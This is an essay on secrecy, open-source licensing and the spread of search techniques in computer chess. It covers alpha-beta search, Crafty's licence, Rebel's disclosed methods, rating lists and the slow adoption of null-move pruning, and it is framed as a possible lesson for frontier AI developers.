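# Secrecy, open source and the spread of techniques in computer chess, and what they suggest about frontier AI developers

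## What is a chess engine, and which parts of it can be kept secret?

Computer chess is the craft of writing programs that play chess. It has been a research subject since the 1950s and a competitive sport since 1970, when the first North American championship for programs was held, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *History*. A world championship followed in 1974. For decades the strongest programs were commercial products whose developers kept their methods secret. From 2005 on, a few programmers published the full source code of strong programs for others to read and build on. Stockfish, now the strongest program, is free, and so is its code. The field therefore has a long record of who hid what, who copied it, and how long an advantage lasted. Researchers who study the companies behind the most capable AI models want to know the same things about them, but have a shorter and patchier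 record.

A chess engine is the part of a chess program that chooses moves. It takes a position and returns a move, usually with a score and the line of play it calculated. A separate program, the interface, displays the board. Since 2000 most engines have used a common text protocol to communicate with interfaces, so a user can swap one engine for another in a minute. Many engines also come with an opening book, a file of prepared moves for the first part of the game.

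### How an engine picks a move

Almost every chess engine combines search with an evaluation function, a design that Claude Shannon and Alan Turing described in the early 1950s. Search looks ahead through possible sequences of moves. There are far too many sequences to follow to the end of the game, so search stops at some depth, which programmers count in plies (single moves by one side). The evaluation function then scores the positions at that depth without looking further ahead.

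A two-ply tree is enough to show the method. White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The scores are from White's side, so White wants a high number and Black a low one. The tree is from *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs (Plaat, 2026), with one number added.

| White plays | Scores after Black's two replies | Black's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 6 | 3 |
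| B | 2 and 9 | 2 |

Black answers A with the reply worth 3 and B with the reply worth 2, so White plays A, and the starting position is worth 3. The 9 is the best score in the tree for White, but it doesn't affect the result because Black would never allow it. Under this rule, which programmers call minimax, the engine works back from the last positions to the first, taking the lowest score wherever it is Black's turn and the highest wherever it is White's.

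Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer while examining fewer positions. Suppose the engine goes through the table from top to bottom and has finished A, so White is sure of at least 3. The engine turns to B, where Black's first reply scores 2. Black can hold White to 2 there, so B cannot beat A, and the engine skips the last position whatever its score.

The saving, here one position in four, grows quickly with depth. If each side always has *w* legal moves, minimax to a depth of *d* plies scores *w*^*d* positions. By the formula Plaat gives, alpha-beta at its best scores only 2*w*^(*d*/2) − 1 of them when *d* is even. With 30 moves a side, a fair figure for chess, and six plies, alpha-beta scores as few as 53,999 positions where minimax scores 729 million. At its best, it lets an engine look about twice as far ahead for the same effort.

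How much the engine can skip depends on the order in which it searches the moves. If it had looked at B first in the small tree, it would have had to score all four positions. So engine authors work hard to guess the best move before searching it. For instance, an engine can search to one ply, then two, then three, each time starting with the move that came out best in the previous round. According to Plaat, the first move that strong programs try is the best one in more than 90% of positions.

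Alpha-beta never changes the result of a search, but other shortcuts occasionally do, and programmers accept the errors so that the engine can search deeper. Null-move pruning skips a line of play if the side to move would still be winning after passing its turn, and late move reductions search the moves that come late in the ordered list to a smaller depth. Whether such a shortcut helps depends on details such as how late a move must come, how much to reduce the depth, and in which positions to avoid the shortcut, and only testing can settle them. Many of the secrets in this history are details of that kind.

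The evaluation function was for a long time a weighted sum that a person wrote by hand:

score = *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* is a feature of the position, such as the balance of pieces, how many moves each side has, or the safety of the kings, and each *c* is the weight of that feature. In an invented example, a pawn counts 100 and each available move counts 4. If White is a pawn ahead but has ten fewer moves than Black, the score is 100 − 40 = 60, a modest advantage for White. The general form of the sum was never secret and is in every textbook, but developers could keep their choice of features and the values of the weights secret. Plaat notes that the teams behind Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, and Chinook, a champion checkers program, spent years refining theirs. The top engines no longer use handwritten evaluation. The Stockfish developers removed theirs in version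 16.1, and the engine now relies entirely on an NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions quickly on an ordinary processor.

### What an author can hide

A programmer writes an engine as source code, which is text in a language such as C++ with names for the parts and comments to explain them. A compiler translates this text into instructions for a particular kind of processor, and buyers of a commercial engine receive only these instructions. The compiled engine plays the same chess, but the comments and most of the names are gone, the compiler has rearranged the logic, and a routine that filled one readable page may have become several hundred unlabelled instructions.

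Still, the file contains everything the engine needs to play. A patient person with a disassembler, a tool that prints out a program's instructions, can work out much of how the engine works. This is called reverse engineering. Compiling makes an engine hard to read, and how hard depends on the reader's skill and persistence.

How well secrecy works also depends on what the author is trying to hide. An idea such as "search late moves less deeply" can be passed on in conversation, and a rival who hears it can write his own version without seeing the original code. Copyright doesn't prevent this, because it protects a program's text but not its method. The rival still has to work out the right details himself, which may take months.

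Code is bulkier than an idea, and people can't pick it up in conversation. To copy it, a rival needs the source or has to rebuild it from the compiled file. Copying tends to leave traces, such as the same odd constants, the same bugs, and the same steps in the same arbitrary order. It saves the copier labour, including the work of finding mistakes. An engine built from another engine's code is a derivative. Chess programmers call it a clone if the changes are slight or the builder hides where the code came from.

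An engine also uses data, which includes opening books, the tuned weights of a handwritten evaluation, and the weights of a neural network. The engine needs to ship with most of this data to play at full strength. A rival can extract the numbers from a compiled program and use them without knowing why they work. The author can still keep secret the test games, training positions and many failed attempts from developing them.

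Anyone who uses a chess engine sees its moves and normally its scores, even if its ideas, code and data are kept secret. With a copy of the engine, they can feed it positions, record the scores and adjust another engine to match. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger model or system is called distillation, and chess programmers do it openly where licences and good manners allow. The Stockfish developers trained the networks of version 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions that they had first rescored with a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, another open engine. An author can prevent this only by never handing out a copy or letting others query one, which leaves rivals little to study beyond the games and papers the author publishes.

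### Publishing code, and on what terms

An author who does publish the code still has to decide what other people may do with it.

*Open source* means that the author releases the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. An engine can be open source whatever its price, and many engines that cost nothing are closed because they come only in compiled form.

*Source-available* means that anyone may read the code, but the licence restricts what else they may do with it. For example, it may forbid commercial use or distributing modified versions. Readers can learn every idea in such an engine and still have no right to build on its code.

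The *GPL*, or GNU General Public License, is an open-source licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified program to offer its source on the same terms. Someone who changes a GPL engine but doesn't distribute it can keep the changes secret. Open licences such as the MIT licence don't have this requirement, so a company may use code under them in a closed product.

### How anyone can tell which engine is stronger

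Engines play each other, and the Elo rating turns the results into a number. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the scale for human players. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A rating gap of 44 points gives the stronger engine an expected score of about 56%, a gap of 100 points about 64%, and a gap of 200 points about 76%. The Stockfish developers reported that version 19 had gained up to 44 points over version 18. They also reported that it won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost, which sounds more dramatic but describes the same improvement. In January 2026 Ed Schröder reported in *Diary STC rating list* that a new build of Stockfish had scored 64.0% in 27,000 games against other engines, so it was about 100 points stronger than the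 average of its opponents. It drew well over half of those games.

Ratings can be compared only within the same pool of players, and only the differences between them are meaningful. Volunteers maintain several public rating lists, each with its own time limits, hardware and choice of opponents. The CEGT list rated Stockfish 18 at 3612 in February 2026, with a margin of error of 11 points either way after 2,800 games (Schüle, 2026, *CEGT*). The same engine is rated 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for chess variants that shuffle the starting position (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). On the first of these two lists, an engine named Reckless is eight points above Stockfish, but that gap is smaller than the margins of error, so it doesn't show which engine is stronger.

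Testers play so many games because of the margins. With as many draws as in Schröder's test, a programmer needs something like 7,000 games to be reasonably sure that a change is worth five points. CEGT has more than two million games on its slower list alone.

Tournaments are older and more famous than the lists, but they give weaker statistical evidence of an engine's strength. The main one today is TCEC, the Top Chess Engine Championship, which runs online with every engine on the same machine. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won in 2026 for the nineteenth time, and the twelfth season in a row. The final lasted 100 games, which is long for a match but still leaves a margin of error of some tens of rating points. The older championships had only a handful of rounds, and their entrants often used hardware of different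 speeds.

Because engines are easy to test, a programmer can check a rumour without trusting an expert. Someone who hears about a new pruning rule can write it in an evening, leave a computer playing fast games against the old version, and learn within days whether the rule helps. A rumour would be much less useful in a field without such a test. Testing also reveals who is ahead. Soon after a new engine goes on sale, strangers will have measured its advantage to within about ten rating points, so every rival learns that something in it works and roughly how much it helps. Historians can also look up the size of a lead.

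The ratings cover only released engines, so a stronger version on an author's own computer does not appear. A rating also combines the effects of search, evaluation and careful programming in a single number, so a sudden jump does not show which of them improved. The lists do not settle who copied whom either, and Banks warns that including an engine, or leaving it out, is no statement about its legality.

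### The main engines, by year of first release

| Year | Engine | Author | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | GNU Chess | Stuart Cracraft and others | Open |
| 1991 | Fritz | Frans Morsch and Mathias Feist | Closed |
| 1993 | Shredder | Stefan Meyer-Kahlen | Closed |
| mid-1990s | Crafty | Robert Hyatt | Source-available |
| 2004 | Fruit | Fabien Letouzey | Open until 2005, then closed |
| 2005 | Rybka | Vasik Rajlich | Closed |
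| 2008 | Stockfish | Tord Romstad, Marco Costalba and Joona Kiiski, later a volunteer community | Open; grew out of Romstad's open engine Glaurung (2004) |
| 2009 | IPPOLIT | Anonymous | Open |
| 2010 | Komodo | Don Dailey and Larry Kaufman | Closed |
| 2010 | Houdini | Robert Houdart | Closed |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | DeepMind | Closed; DeepMind published papers and never the program |
| 2018 | Leela Chess Zero | Gary Linscott and volunteers | Open |
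| 2021 | Fat Fritz 2 | ChessBase | Stockfish's open code with a different network, sold commercially |

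## What did chess programmers publish before 2005, and what did commercial authors hide?

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote the first published article on how to program a computer to play chess, according to Ensmenger's *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011). He explained how a machine could store a position and offered two practical ways to choose a move. A type A program examines every move to a fixed depth, while a type B program drops the unpromising moves and looks further along the rest.

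Marsland wrote in *Computer Chess and Search* (1991) that most early programs were based on Shannon's paper. Programmers, including some who sold their work, were still using its terms four decades later. The booklet for the 1989 world championship described the Mephisto Rebel, a chess computer sold in shops, as something between Shannon's type A and type B, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Rebel*.

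### Tournaments, books and a journal

The computer scientist Monroe Newborn turned a suggestion for a public demonstration of chess programs into the first North American championship, held in 1970 with eight entrants. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American society of computer scientists, sponsored it, and it became an annual event. Marsland, whose program played in the first one, valued these tournaments as a "public testing ground for new algorithms and data structures". Rivals also met there, often with hours to fill between games.

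In the forum thread *ethical dilemma*, Robert Hyatt, whose program Cray Blitz won the world championship in 1983, wrote that programmers might keep a secret for a tournament but told each other afterwards what they were doing. He thought computer chess would be "a decade or two behind" if the programmers of the 1970s and 1980s had taken advice and given none back. Nobody can check that estimate, and Hyatt has always argued for openness.

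He also gave an example in *LMR by another name* of how such talk worked. Before the 1996 microcomputer championship in Jakarta, he accidentally broke his program so that it tried only captures in the last couple of plies, which made it much faster. He discussed this with Bruce Moreland, a rival programmer, who experimented with it too. Both liked the speed, but they thought it was dangerous to cut so much when few programs could search ten plies. They also thought a championship was the wrong time to test it, so they left the idea for later.

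In 1977 chess programmers formed the International Computer Chess Association (ICCA), which became the International Computer Games Association (ICGA) in 2002. Its quarterly journal printed research articles, short notes and reviews. In 1986 it published Marsland's *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, which surveyed ways to stop searching unprofitable lines. The ICGA's contents list also includes a 1988 article on how errors in evaluation arise and propagate. Anyone who could pay for a subscription, including commercial authors, could read the journal.

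The builders of the strongest programs also described them at length. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University wrote a chapter on Chess 4.5 for a 1977 book that many later programmers used as a manual. Chess 4.5 was their version of the program that dominated American tournaments in the 1970s. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories published the design of Belle, which had special circuits for generating and evaluating moves and became world champion in 1980. Belle's success surprised many researchers in artificial intelligence because it was good evidence that deeper search could make up for a lack of chess knowledge. A group from Carnegie Mellon University built Deep Thought, the champion of 1989, which people called "Belle on a chip".

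Deep Thought's designers described it in a 1990 collection that Marsland edited with Jonathan Schaeffer. Chapters on Hitech, another Carnegie Mellon machine, and on Cray Blitz follow, and the three chapters total about 75 pages. In the preface, Thompson (1990) joked that the reader would now learn the secrets of three of the strongest programs, then added, "Actually, there are no real secrets here". He wrote that all three were intensive applications of technology and known techniques.

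The remark is easy to believe for those machines, because Hitech and Deep Thought used custom chips and Cray Blitz ran on a Cray supercomputer. The Kibitzer, a chess column, described Deep Thought's predecessor ChipTest as fast special hardware running "a fairly crude program". A reader of the 1990 book could understand what the designers had done but could not afford to repeat it.

### What IBM disclosed about Deep Blue

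Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell took their work on Deep Thought to IBM, where they built Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2002, they and their colleague Joseph Hoane published a full description of the machine in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. It covers the chess chips, how hundreds of them shared the search, and an evaluation function with about 8,000 features. IBM also put the machine's logs of the match games on its website.

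IBM never released the program or sold the chips, however, and it retired the machine after the match, so nobody outside the company could measure its strength. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, did appear in public. Ed Schröder, the Dutch programmer who wrote Rebel, played it between rounds at the 1999 world championship in Paderborn and describes the games in *More stories* (Schröder, 2015). Rebel ran on an ordinary laptop and searched 30,000 to 40,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue Junior, by his estimate, searched at least two million. Rebel scored 2½ points out of 3. Christophe Théron, who wrote the commercial engine Chess Tiger, then scored 1½ out of 3 on a slower laptop.

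Six games prove little about the demonstration version and less about the machine that beat Kasparov. But although IBM was willing to explain its design in a journal, its programmer protested when Schröder published the games on his website, gave reasons why the machine had played badly, and demanded that he take them down. Schröder got tired of the emails and removed the games, then put them back years later.

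### Crafty: readable, but not open source

In the mid-1990s Hyatt, by then at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, wrote Crafty, a successor to Cray Blitz for ordinary computers, and released its complete source code. A paper describes a method in outline, but anyone could read Crafty's code to find the exact conditions under which a strong program skipped a move, then change a line, recompile it and see how its results changed.

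Hyatt's licence for Crafty was stricter than many users expected. *Crafty's New Copyright* (Serice, 1999), a post to a mailing list for the free operating system Debian, reproduces its text. The licence allowed personal use and forbade any other reproduction without Hyatt's written permission. Entering all or part of the program in a computer chess competition also required permission, and anyone who obtained it had to play under the name Crafty so that the program's ancestry would be known. Anyone who changed the software had to make the changes public.

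Until then, Debian had distributed Crafty in its main section, which it reserves for free software. Serice thought the new terms moved it to the section for non-free programs. He was right by any usual definition, because the licence did not let people pass the program on or use it as they liked. Hyatt's rule on changes went further than the GPL in one respect, because it covered even changes that nobody distributed.

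Hyatt drew the contrast himself years later in the thread *FIDE Ethics Commission ruling on ICGA/Rybka complaint*, where he wrote that the GPL sets no limits on how, where or when people use the code. Someone objected there that the tournament clause had no legal force, but the ICGA respected it anyway. The Dutch programmer H. G. Muller recalled in the thread that when a team wanted to enter GridChess, which used code from Crafty and another engine, the organisers asked Hyatt for permission.

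So Hyatt let rivals learn everything they could from his program but kept control over who could use it to compete. "There is obviously no financial incentive. Just a moral one," he wrote in *GPL discussion, sense and nonsense*. Other programmers had helped him when he started, and he wanted the leading programmers to explain their methods so that others could duplicate them and then move ahead.

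### How commercial authors earned a living

Commercial authors earned their living from their programs. In the 1980s they mostly worked for makers of dedicated chess computers, which were boards with a processor and a program built in. Schröder worked from 1984 until about 1993 for Hegener & Glaser, the Munich company behind the Mephisto brand. The company held exclusive rights to his work and depended largely on him and two other programmers, Richard Lang and Frans Morsch. His program had to fit into at most 48 kilobytes of permanent memory and 8 kilobytes of working memory. Once or twice a year he posted a chip containing a new version to Munich.

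Then the PC overtook the special hardware, and Hegener & Glaser headed for bankruptcy. Schröder moved Rebel to the PC, and distributors outbid each other for it. One offered him a signed cheque for $40,000 just for promising to negotiate with that distributor first. Schröder declined and went into business for himself.

There was no established price for a chess program on a floppy disk, so the distributor of Lang's Chess Genius tried 199 German marks, or $149, and the makers of M-Chess, Hiarcs, Rebel and Fritz followed. Existing customers got each update at half price. By Schröder's account, this lasted four or five years, until ChessBase, the German company that sells Fritz, halved its price just after he had released a new version of Rebel. He matched the cut at once and compensated the customers who had just paid the old price. He had little choice, because a program made most of its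 money in its first three months.

Around 2001 his company, Schröder BV, estimated that more than 400,000 people had bought its programs. Mass-market buyers were more numerous and cared less about rating points. In *Is it time to make chess tiger free engine*, Corbit estimated that Chessmaster had sold over five million copies, though he said he had no exact figures. Chessmaster was cheap and sold in American supermarkets, while the stronger specialist programs were sold in chess shops or online.

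Customers also eventually stop paying for stronger programs. Schröder thought the commercial authors had destroyed their own market by the end of the 1990s, because a customer whose three-year-old program already beat him had no reason to buy another. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's founders, argued in 2010, in the discussion where Hyatt gave his reasons, that guarding secrets for commercial advantage was pointless because strength no longer sold programs. More than 200,000 people had downloaded his earlier engine, Glaurung, for the iPhone, and none of those who wrote to him had complained that it was too weak.

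### What they kept back, and how

Commercial authors used copy protection to protect their sales, but protected their methods in other ways. When Schröder released Rebel 6.0 in 1994, he or a colleague had to treat each of the first 1,000 disks by hand, which took three to five minutes per disk, and buyers could install the program only three times. Customers complained, and disks failed. In 1997 he dropped the protection, saw no fall in sales, and concluded that pirates were free advertising.

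Commercial authors sold only the compiled program to protect their methods, but this did not hide everything. In 1994 a German magazine discovered that Rebel 6.0 contained three of the 30 positions in the test it used to rank programs. Schröder had been experimenting with a way for Rebel to store positions and had forgotten to remove the data. When he remembered, he was unwilling to pay for a new production run. The stored positions inflated Rebel's score on the test, and some fellow programmers held it against him for years.

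Authors could also mislead reviewers. One reviewer had written that a new Rebel was not much stronger because it hardly searched more positions per second. Schröder knew that speed was a poor measure of strength, since a program that searches the right positions can do with fewer. So in the next version, Rebel 8.0, he counted some positions twice. The reviewer praised the higher speed, which came from the double counting, and reported that the new Rebel was obviously stronger. Rebel 8.0 was in fact stronger, and it topped the rating list of the SSDF, a group of Swedish volunteers, with a lead of 65 points.

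Commercial authors mostly said little, though, about how their engines worked. On a Schröder BV web page describing several engines, the entry for Comet, by Ulrich Türke, lists its search algorithm, its three memory tables and the size of its null-move reductions, and credits GNU Chess, an open program, with originally guiding the design. The entry for Théron's Gambit Tiger mentions "a new king safety concept" without explaining it. Schröder BV told buyers of Rebel that the evaluation function contained over 200 specific pieces of chess knowledge, and gave them a setting to weigh knowledge against search depth, but did not give them the list or the weights.

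Théron (2004) wrote in *Re: not using nullmove?*, a February 2004 post on the online forum Computer Chess Club, that he hid the details of Chess Tiger "to protect my work a little bit" but described his way of working to give something back. He advised readers to compute nothing before the program needs it, to assume that any change may make the program weaker, and to build a very accurate way of measuring progress, without which he said there would be no progress at all. He also told them to work on search, because an extra ply was worth more than almost anything they could add to a reasonable evaluation function.

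When someone complained that his posts were vague, Théron gave reasons for keeping them that way. If he told everything, he said, others might end up making a copy of Tiger, they would have no fun, and they would be too busy with his ideas to have their own. He thought the many people then studying Crafty's source "will go nowhere". The worry about copies was a fair business reason. The other reasons sound like a defence of his income presented as concern for learners, though he may well have meant them. He also told readers that they needed an accurate test, but didn't explain how he had built his.

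### What Schröder revealed when he retired

Schröder retired from competition in 2003 and published almost everything he knew about how Rebel worked, in "How Rebel Plays Chess". Its subjects include move ordering, pruning, reductions, king safety and pawn endings, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The document is the best available evidence of what a leading commercial author had been hiding, because his competitors read it and discussed it in public.

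One technique let the engine check, with little computation, whether a piece was in danger of capture. For every square, and for each side, Rebel kept one byte, or eight binary digits. Three digits counted the attackers, and the other five recorded which types of piece were among them: pawn, knight or bishop, rook, queen, king. The engine could then look up the result of the captures in a table calculated in advance, instead of playing them out.

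The method is fast but sometimes misidentifies the attackers. If two rooks and a knight attack a square, the byte holds 3 for the number of attackers, 16 for "knight or bishop" and 32 for "rook", for a total of 51. One rook and two knights also make 51. Romstad (2004), in *Re: hanging pieces in rebel*, advised programmers to assume in such cases that there were two of the less valuable piece, and to do a slower, exact calculation where it mattered. Schröder estimated that the method was wrong in between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand cases. He had designed it in the early 1980s for an eight-bit processor, so he could not add a ninth bit to separate knights from bishops.

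Romstad's own tables were already similar, with nine digits, as Romstad (2003) told Schröder in *Re: table-based SEE*. He soon stopped looking up the results and calculated them as needed, at about the same speed. Schröder admitted that calculating them in advance had made Rebel less than 1% faster. Forum members had been discussing Rebel's treatment of threatened pieces since January 2003, so Romstad may have taken something from it. Either way, Romstad, an amateur, had the technique within a year and soon replaced part of it.

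A second technique detected mate. When Rebel's evaluation function recognised certain patterns, such as a white queen about to give mate on g7, it immediately returned the score for mate and the engine searched no further. Romstad had come to value this kind of detection for a different reason. He thought it was too dangerous to prune a position without knowing whether it contained a mate threat.

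The document also covered futility pruning, which means skipping quiet moves near the end of the search when the side to move is too far behind for them to save it. The technique was widely known. Hyatt later recognised that he and Moreland had tried a form of it in 1996, and in 2004 Théron was debating its side effects on the forum on the assumption that every reader knew it.

The best-informed amateurs already knew all three by 2004, but keeping them secret may still have been useful earlier. A trick that Schröder devised in the early 1980s, when programs had a few kilobytes to work in, may have given him an advantage for years before others found it or stopped needing it.

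### Did secret methods put the commercial engines ahead?

Thompson's remark does not settle this, because he was writing about three machines from universities and laboratories whose designers had just explained them in print. None was for sale, and he made no claim about Mephisto or Rebel.

The rating lists are a better guide. Corbit reproduced the top of the SSDF list for 27 December 2001, by which time all the leading programs ran on ordinary PCs. These are the six that the testers ran on identical processors:

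| Engine | Rating | Margin of error (points either way, about) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess Tiger 14.0 | 2715 | 37 |
| Deep Fritz | 2711 | 36 |
| Gambit Tiger 2.0 | 2696 | 40 |
| Junior 7.0 | 2681 | 37 |
| Shredder 5.32 | 2664 | 34 |
| Gandalf 4.32h | 2647 | 35 |

Only 68 points separate the first of these six engines from the sixth, although they came from five different sources all working in secret. The gap between the top two is far smaller than the margins of error. If one author had a decisive method that the others lacked, his engine should have been rated well above the others. The authors may all have known roughly the same things, or each may have had private tricks of about the same total value, and we can't tell which from the list.

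Crafty is the natural comparison because its methods were public. It was usually well below the commercial leaders on the rating lists, but in the 2004 world championship it scored as many points as Fritz, which took third place. Crafty had slightly faster hardware, and a single tournament is a small sample, but a program with no secrets was at least close enough to compete with the professionals.

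The best evidence for a secret that mattered is Hyatt's recollection of Shredder, the engine of the German programmer Stefan Meyer-Kahlen. In the discussion of late move reductions, Hyatt wrote that Shredder was suddenly searching two, three or four plies deeper than everyone else. Meyer-Kahlen appeared to have been the first to get such reductions working well, and he explained the method only once others were using it. Going by what Théron said about the value of a single ply, the extra depth would have been a large advantage. Hyatt was writing years later and gave no date, but he had no reason to flatter a commercial rival, and he had tried something similar himself and failed to make it work.

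Others had experimented with reductions as early as the 1980s, so the basic idea was not Meyer-Kahlen's. If Hyatt was right, Meyer-Kahlen had a version with the correct exceptions and reduction amounts. Finding these takes long testing, which is easier for someone who does it for a living. In the thread where Hyatt defended open exchange, one scientist defended the commercial authors, saying that he could give his results away because the government paid his salary, while a programmer who sold his engine could work on it full time only because people bought it.

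## Why did published search ideas take years to spread?

Secrecy can't explain the slow start of null-move pruning, though it may have kept Shredder's version of late move reductions from its rivals for a while. Three Soviet programmers described a form of null-move pruning in a journal in 1975, but most engine authors didn't use it until the 1990s. Late move reductions were also obscure for a long time, then became popular within months in 2005.

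### How null-move pruning works

In nearly every chess position, some legal move is better than passing. So if a player could pass and still have a very good position, some legal move would be at least as good. The rules forbid passing, but an engine can test a pass inside its search.

The test tells the engine when it can stop early. During an alpha-beta search, every position has an upper limit, which programmers call beta. If the score reaches beta, the opponent already has a better option earlier in the line and will avoid the position, so its exact score no longer matters. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2002), in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, give the standard procedure for a position with *d* plies left to search:

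1. If the side to move is in check, or the opponent has just passed, the engine leaves out the test and goes to step 5.
2. Otherwise it passes. The pieces stay where they are, and the turn goes to the opponent.
3. It searches the new position to a depth of *d* − *R* − 1 plies, only to find out whether the score reaches beta.
4. If the score does reach beta, the engine abandons the position without trying a single real move.
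5. In every other case, the engine searches the real moves to the full depth.

After a real move the engine would search *d* − 1 plies. The test searches *R* fewer, where *R* is the reduction. Suppose 8 plies remain, *R* is 2, and the engine searches six moves in each position, the average CRoberson gives for plain alpha-beta search in the forum thread *Hardware vs Software*. The test goes 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 plies deep and searches about 6⁵, or 7,800, positions. The full search covers 6⁸, or about 1.7 million. The engine therefore saves more than 99% of the work when the test succeeds, and adds less than half a percent when it fails.

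The test gives the wrong answer in zugzwang, a position where every move makes things worse for the player who has to move. Zugzwang is rare in the middle of the game but common when the players have only kings and pawns left, so engines switch the test off in those endgames.

A more frequent error comes from the shallower search. If the opponent has a threat that takes seven plies to carry out, a five-ply test misses it, and the engine trusts a position that is about to collapse. A larger *R* saves more work and misses more threats. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu measured this by searching 138 positions from a tactics book to ten plies:

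| *R* | Positions searched (billions) | Problems solved, out of 138 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 71 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 66 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 65 |

Raising *R* from 1 to 2 removed more than 80% of the work and lost five solutions. The loss was larger on forced mates: of 353 positions with a mate in five moves, the engine solved 347 with *R* = 1 and 292 with *R* = 2. A programmer who looked only at mate problems would have had good reason not to use the method.

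### Eighteen years in print

Georgy Adelson-Velskiy, Vladimir Arlazarov and Mikhail Donskoy wrote Kaissa, the Soviet program that won the first world computer chess championship in 1974. Their paper *Some Methods of Controlling the Tree Search in Chess Programs*, published in 1975 and again in a 1988 collection, presented exhaustive search with cut-offs as their method. Beal, a London computer scientist who had worked on null moves himself, wrote in his thesis *The Nature of Minimax Search* (1999) that one of their several smaller heuristics allowed a null move when the program was ahead in material.

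Hyatt first heard of null-move pruning in person, at the 1977 world championship in Toronto. He recalled the conversation in *Kuhn* (2000), a forum discussion about whether null-move pruning had been a scientific revolution. Donskoy overheard Hyatt telling someone, Hyatt thought Thompson, about using a pass to detect threats. Hyatt's program made a move, passed, and then looked at what it could win next. Donskoy tried to explain what Kaissa did, but the championship was hectic and his English was limited, so they never got far into the details.

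Beal published papers on the null move in 1986, 1989 and 1990. His program passed its turn and then evaluated the position without searching further. He used this method mainly in the quiescence search, the extra search at the end of each line that settles captures and threats before the engine uses a score. His program solved 276 of 300 positions from a book of combinations. Belle had solved 273, and Beal estimated that his program could match that with about a fifteenth of Belle's effort.

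Engine authors later adopted a different version, in which the program passes and then searches to a reduced depth. Beal had heard in private discussions that a few programs passed in the ordinary search, and he wrote that the technique "may have some benefit".

Goetsch and Campbell (1990), in *Experiments with the Null-Move Heuristic*, gave results for the reduced-depth version of the heuristic and described how to use it in a general chess program. They promised faster search "with only a small chance of error". Their chapter appeared in the same collection as the descriptions of Deep Thought, Hitech and Cray Blitz.

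Donninger (1993) then described a recursive version in the ICCA's journal, in which the engine may pass more than once in the same line, though never twice in a row, so the savings multiply. He tested it in tournament games against strong human players and on special positions. He concluded, very cautiously, that his results "do not falsify the hypothesis" that the method deserved serious consideration.

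Recursive null moves got their public proof in May 1995, when Fritz, which used them with *R* = 2, won the world championship in Hong Kong on a personal computer with a 90 MHz Pentium processor. *When computers play chess* (1995), a column written just after the event, reported a sensation, because Fritz had beaten IBM's entry, a prototype of Deep Blue, in a field of 24.

### Three accounts of what persuaded programmers

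Moreland (2000), in *Kuhn*, credited Donninger's article with setting off the enthusiastic adoption of the null move among amateurs and academics, who wrote most of the programs and did almost all of the talking about them. Until he read the article, Moreland had taken the null move for "some goofy academic thing". He compared the earlier work to articles about nitroglycerine as a heart medicine that don't mention that it explodes. He remembered Beal's 1989 paper as mostly about quiescence search, and said that nobody would read it and rush to put null-move pruning in the main search.

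Vincent Diepeveen, who wrote the engine Diep, credited Fritz instead. In a 2009 thread, also titled *Hardware vs Software*, he wrote that programmers began to use null moves only after Fritz won the title, and that Donninger's publication "in 1991" had persuaded nobody. The article dates from 1993, so it came two years before Fritz's title, not four. Diepeveen was also wrong that nobody used the method earlier. Hyatt replied that Cray Blitz used it at the 1989 world championship, with *R* = 1 and without recursion, but agreed that Fritz got everyone to use *R* = 2.

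Hyatt thought the null move had evolved gradually, and that several academic programs used it in the early 1980s. He dated his own first use to about 1981, after Beal gave him something to read. That date is hard to reconcile with Beal's publications, since his 1980 paper is a mathematical analysis of minimax and his first on null moves appeared in 1986. Hyatt may have had an early manuscript, but in 2009 he gave 1986 as the date of the first discussion. The earliest use in his account that doesn't depend on the disputed date is in the 1989 version of Cray Blitz.

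The three men were partly talking about different people. Hyatt was describing a few university programmers who knew Beal or met the Kaissa team, while Moreland was describing the amateurs, including himself. Diepeveen's claim holds best for the choice of *R* = 2, where Hyatt agreed with him. I trust Moreland most on the amateurs because he was reporting what changed his own mind.

It is harder to tell when commercial programmers adopted the null move. Heinz (1999), a German researcher with a strong program of his own, wrote that it became popular in microcomputer programs around 1990, three years before Donninger's article. Moreland suspected that the top professionals either already had it or had another way to get the same effect.

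In *Selective Searching*, Théron (1998) responded to another forum member who had asked why Rebel and Hiarcs, which led the Swedish rating list, didn't use null moves if they were so effective. Théron said there were other ways to use the observation behind null moves. A program can check directly whether any of its pieces is in danger, and if none is and the score is already above beta, it can stop. This takes longer per position than a null-move search, but the program examines fewer positions. Théron would bet that many who denied using null moves were "only playing with the words".

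### Why so many authors waited

When Donninger's article recommended skipping whole branches, engine authors had spent nearly two decades learning to distrust programs that skipped moves. Until the mid-1970s, most programs searched only a few plausible moves. They overlooked tactics and lost regularly once rivals could search every move to five plies or more. Belle, Hitech, Deep Thought and Cray Blitz all did well by searching almost everything, so the article seemed to be bringing back an old mistake.

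The method was also worse on slow computers. Hyatt began with recursive null moves and *R* = 2 in Crafty when it searched only five or six plies in fast games. He recalled that the method then hid "mate threats that a beginner could spot". For a year or more he kept changing *R* from 2 to 1 and back again, and stopped only when faster hardware had made such shallow searches rare. By 2000 Crafty searched ten to twelve plies in fast games and the failures had almost disappeared.

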